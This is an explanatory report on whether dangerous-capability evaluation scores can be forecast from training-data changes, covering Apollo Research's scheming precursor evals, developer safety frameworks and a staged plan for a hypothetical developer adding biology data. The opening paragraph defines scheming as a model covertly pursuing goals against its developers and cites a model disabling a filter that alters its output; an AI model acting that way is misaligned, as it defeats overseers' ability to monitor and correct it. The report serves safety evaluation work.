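Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a check on early-warning tests for another capability, scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo wrote tests of two abilities that it expected a model to need for scheming. One was reasoning about itself, for instance by noticing that a filter was altering its output and disabling it. The other was keeping track of what another person knows. That December, Apollo published tests that measured scheming directly.

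Apollo later compared 22 models' results on the early tests and the scheming tests, running each test 100 times per model. The early tests had low to medium predictive power. Their easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were no help or misleading. Apollo also looked for a score on the early tests below which no model did well on the scheming tests. Some pairs of thresholds gave few misses, meaning models that scored below the early threshold but above the scheming one, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold of 0.85. Apollo considered the miss rate the main concern and judged the results unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

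The hard versions failed because they usually depended on one unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. A test can't give early warning of an ability if it is harder than the ability itself. A small proxy model that scores at chance on virology can't give a warning either. Apollo could also see which early tests had predicted best, whereas a real forecaster would have had to choose beforehand.

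This was an informal analysis of a small set of tests, and scheming depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. The results are weak evidence about how predictable virology scores are, but they show that a plausible connection between two tests still needs to be checked. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a later forum post, also concludes that easy-to-run proxies for scheming are unreliable, and that their errors don't average out. Apollo advises testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible.

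### What developers and safety frameworks ask for now

Current guidance treats training data mainly as something to filter. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists filtering among the common ways to stop a model from gaining harmful knowledge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by Isabella Duan and co-authors, counts filtering as one of five current safeguards, along with post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluation before deployment. In that review, evaluations inform the decision to deploy a model, after it has already learned from the data.

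Rules for when to repeat a full evaluation are often based on compute and time. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's triggers in November 2025 were a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for more efficient training, or six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic may have changed them since. The invented developer's biology data could easily fail to set off triggers like these. If its model was pretrained on two trillion tokens, another 200 billion would add only 10% to the training compute.

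METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, includes a check on training data. A company may rely on inexpensive tests while its models stay below set scores for general ability and hazardous knowledge, and while it hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data. For biological data, METR's point of comparison is the amount used to train a typical large language model. If any condition fails, the company must test more thoroughly and add safeguards where necessary.

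This check is easy to apply because the developer only has to know what is in its data and doesn't need a forecast. But METR's example is biological sequence data, so a company could dispute whether papers and laboratory protocols count. The template also names cyberattack as a danger but has no similar check for security text or code.

For companies that have passed those limits, METR's template requires a safety case before each further scale-up of a leading model. The company has to argue that the next round of training won't take the model past a danger threshold for which the company lacks safeguards, and a third party has to approve the argument. This argument is a forecast, but the template's scaling laws relate scores to compute and to the effort spent drawing out a model's abilities, and don't cover changes in the training data.

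The most direct request comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They ask developers of models with published weights to retest whenever the training data changes materially, instead of relying on earlier results. They also want risk analysis to begin before development, while the developer can still change the data. But they acknowledge that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Without that knowledge, a developer can't reliably tell before training whether a change is material.

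European rules may also encourage such forecasts. METR has written an example framework linked to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with sections on forecasting and on reassessing a model after material changes. The example shows how a company might respond to the code, but it doesn't create a legal duty to forecast the effect of new data.

Public disclosure is still limited, and even Moonshot didn't say how much security data it had removed. A more useful report would give the number of flagged tokens (counting repeats), the classifier's threshold, the forecast and the measured change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists shared filters for weapons-related text as a priority. If developers used the same filter, outsiders could at least compare their counts.

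### Acting on a forecast that nobody has validated

The hypothetical developer has to decide what to do with its biology data before anyone completes such a study. It can still use a forecast if it proceeds in stages and can stop at each one.

The developer should first write down its decisions. Besides withdrawing the inability claim at 50%, it could commit to pausing the run at 47% and give someone outside the training team the authority to order the pause. The three-point margin allows for what the model might learn before the next test. METR (2025) similarly bases safety margins on the level of uncertainty, so an untested forecasting method is a reason for a wider margin.

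The developer would then run a hazard classifier over the 20 billion tokens and have experts read the highest-scoring documents. The developer could immediately remove any that were plainly hazardous and of little use to biologists. Finding few hazardous documents wouldn't show that the rest of the corpus was safe.

The developer would next train trial branches with the planned share of biology and run the full list of evaluations on them. Comparing one branch with the biology to one without it would reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more, so finding no change in a single pair would be very weak evidence that the biology had no effect. If the branches suggested a score near 50%, the developer could reduce the share of biology, leave out the detailed virology, or prepare stronger security and safeguards before going ahead.

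During the full run, the developer would test checkpoints after perhaps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens. At the earlier example's rate of one point per doubling, it would expect a score of about 44% after 40 billion tokens and 45% after 80 billion. If the model scored 47% after 40 billion, the forecast would have failed, and the developer would pause with four-fifths of the run left.

A checkpoint's score can understate the final score because the learning rate is still high, so the developer could also test short branches of the training run in which the rate falls to zero. The developer should protect every checkpoint against theft in case the forecast is wrong.

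After a pause, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint and continue without the virology data, or finish the run and treat the model as potentially dangerous. If it finished the run, it would need a different safety argument and perhaps a trial with novices.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should also test how the model responds to fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced user could get from it that way. The added biology data might barely change the virology score but make the model much quicker to learn from hazardous papers later. To check for this, the developer should fine-tune branches trained with and without that data on the same small set of hazard-related text, under tight security, and compare the results.

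It could also delay publication. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access began. Its full weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete.

### Could a forecast make things worse?

A forecast of no change may give false assurance. Managers who expect the score to stay the same have a reason to shorten the later tests, especially when a release is behind schedule. A safety case that cites a forecast may also look better supported than one that doesn't, even though the forecasting method has no record of success on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

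One protection is a rule that forecasts can add precautions but never remove them. If a forecast predicted a rise in dangerous capabilities, the developer would test earlier, tighten security or change the data. If it predicted no change, the developer would keep its usual tests and safeguards, so a wrong prediction would leave it no less prepared than having no forecast.

The rule doesn't prevent every misuse. A developer could try several methods and report only the most reassuring result. It could also remove the papers behind the WMDP questions while keeping others that teach the same skills, which would lower the forecast and the measured score without making the model much safer. An outside reviewer who received every forecast before training could catch selective reporting, but detecting that kind of data removal would require a test that the people choosing the data had never seen.

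Under this rule, a forecast doesn't reduce the testing needed after training, so its value has to come from early warnings and better choices of data. No one knows how often those warnings are right. Developers could find out gradually by recording each forecast and running enough comparison branches to check it. But a company that made five large additions a year would need six years to collect 30 trials, even if every addition raised a hazardous score. A useful record would probably require several companies to pool their results, including the forecasts that were wrong.
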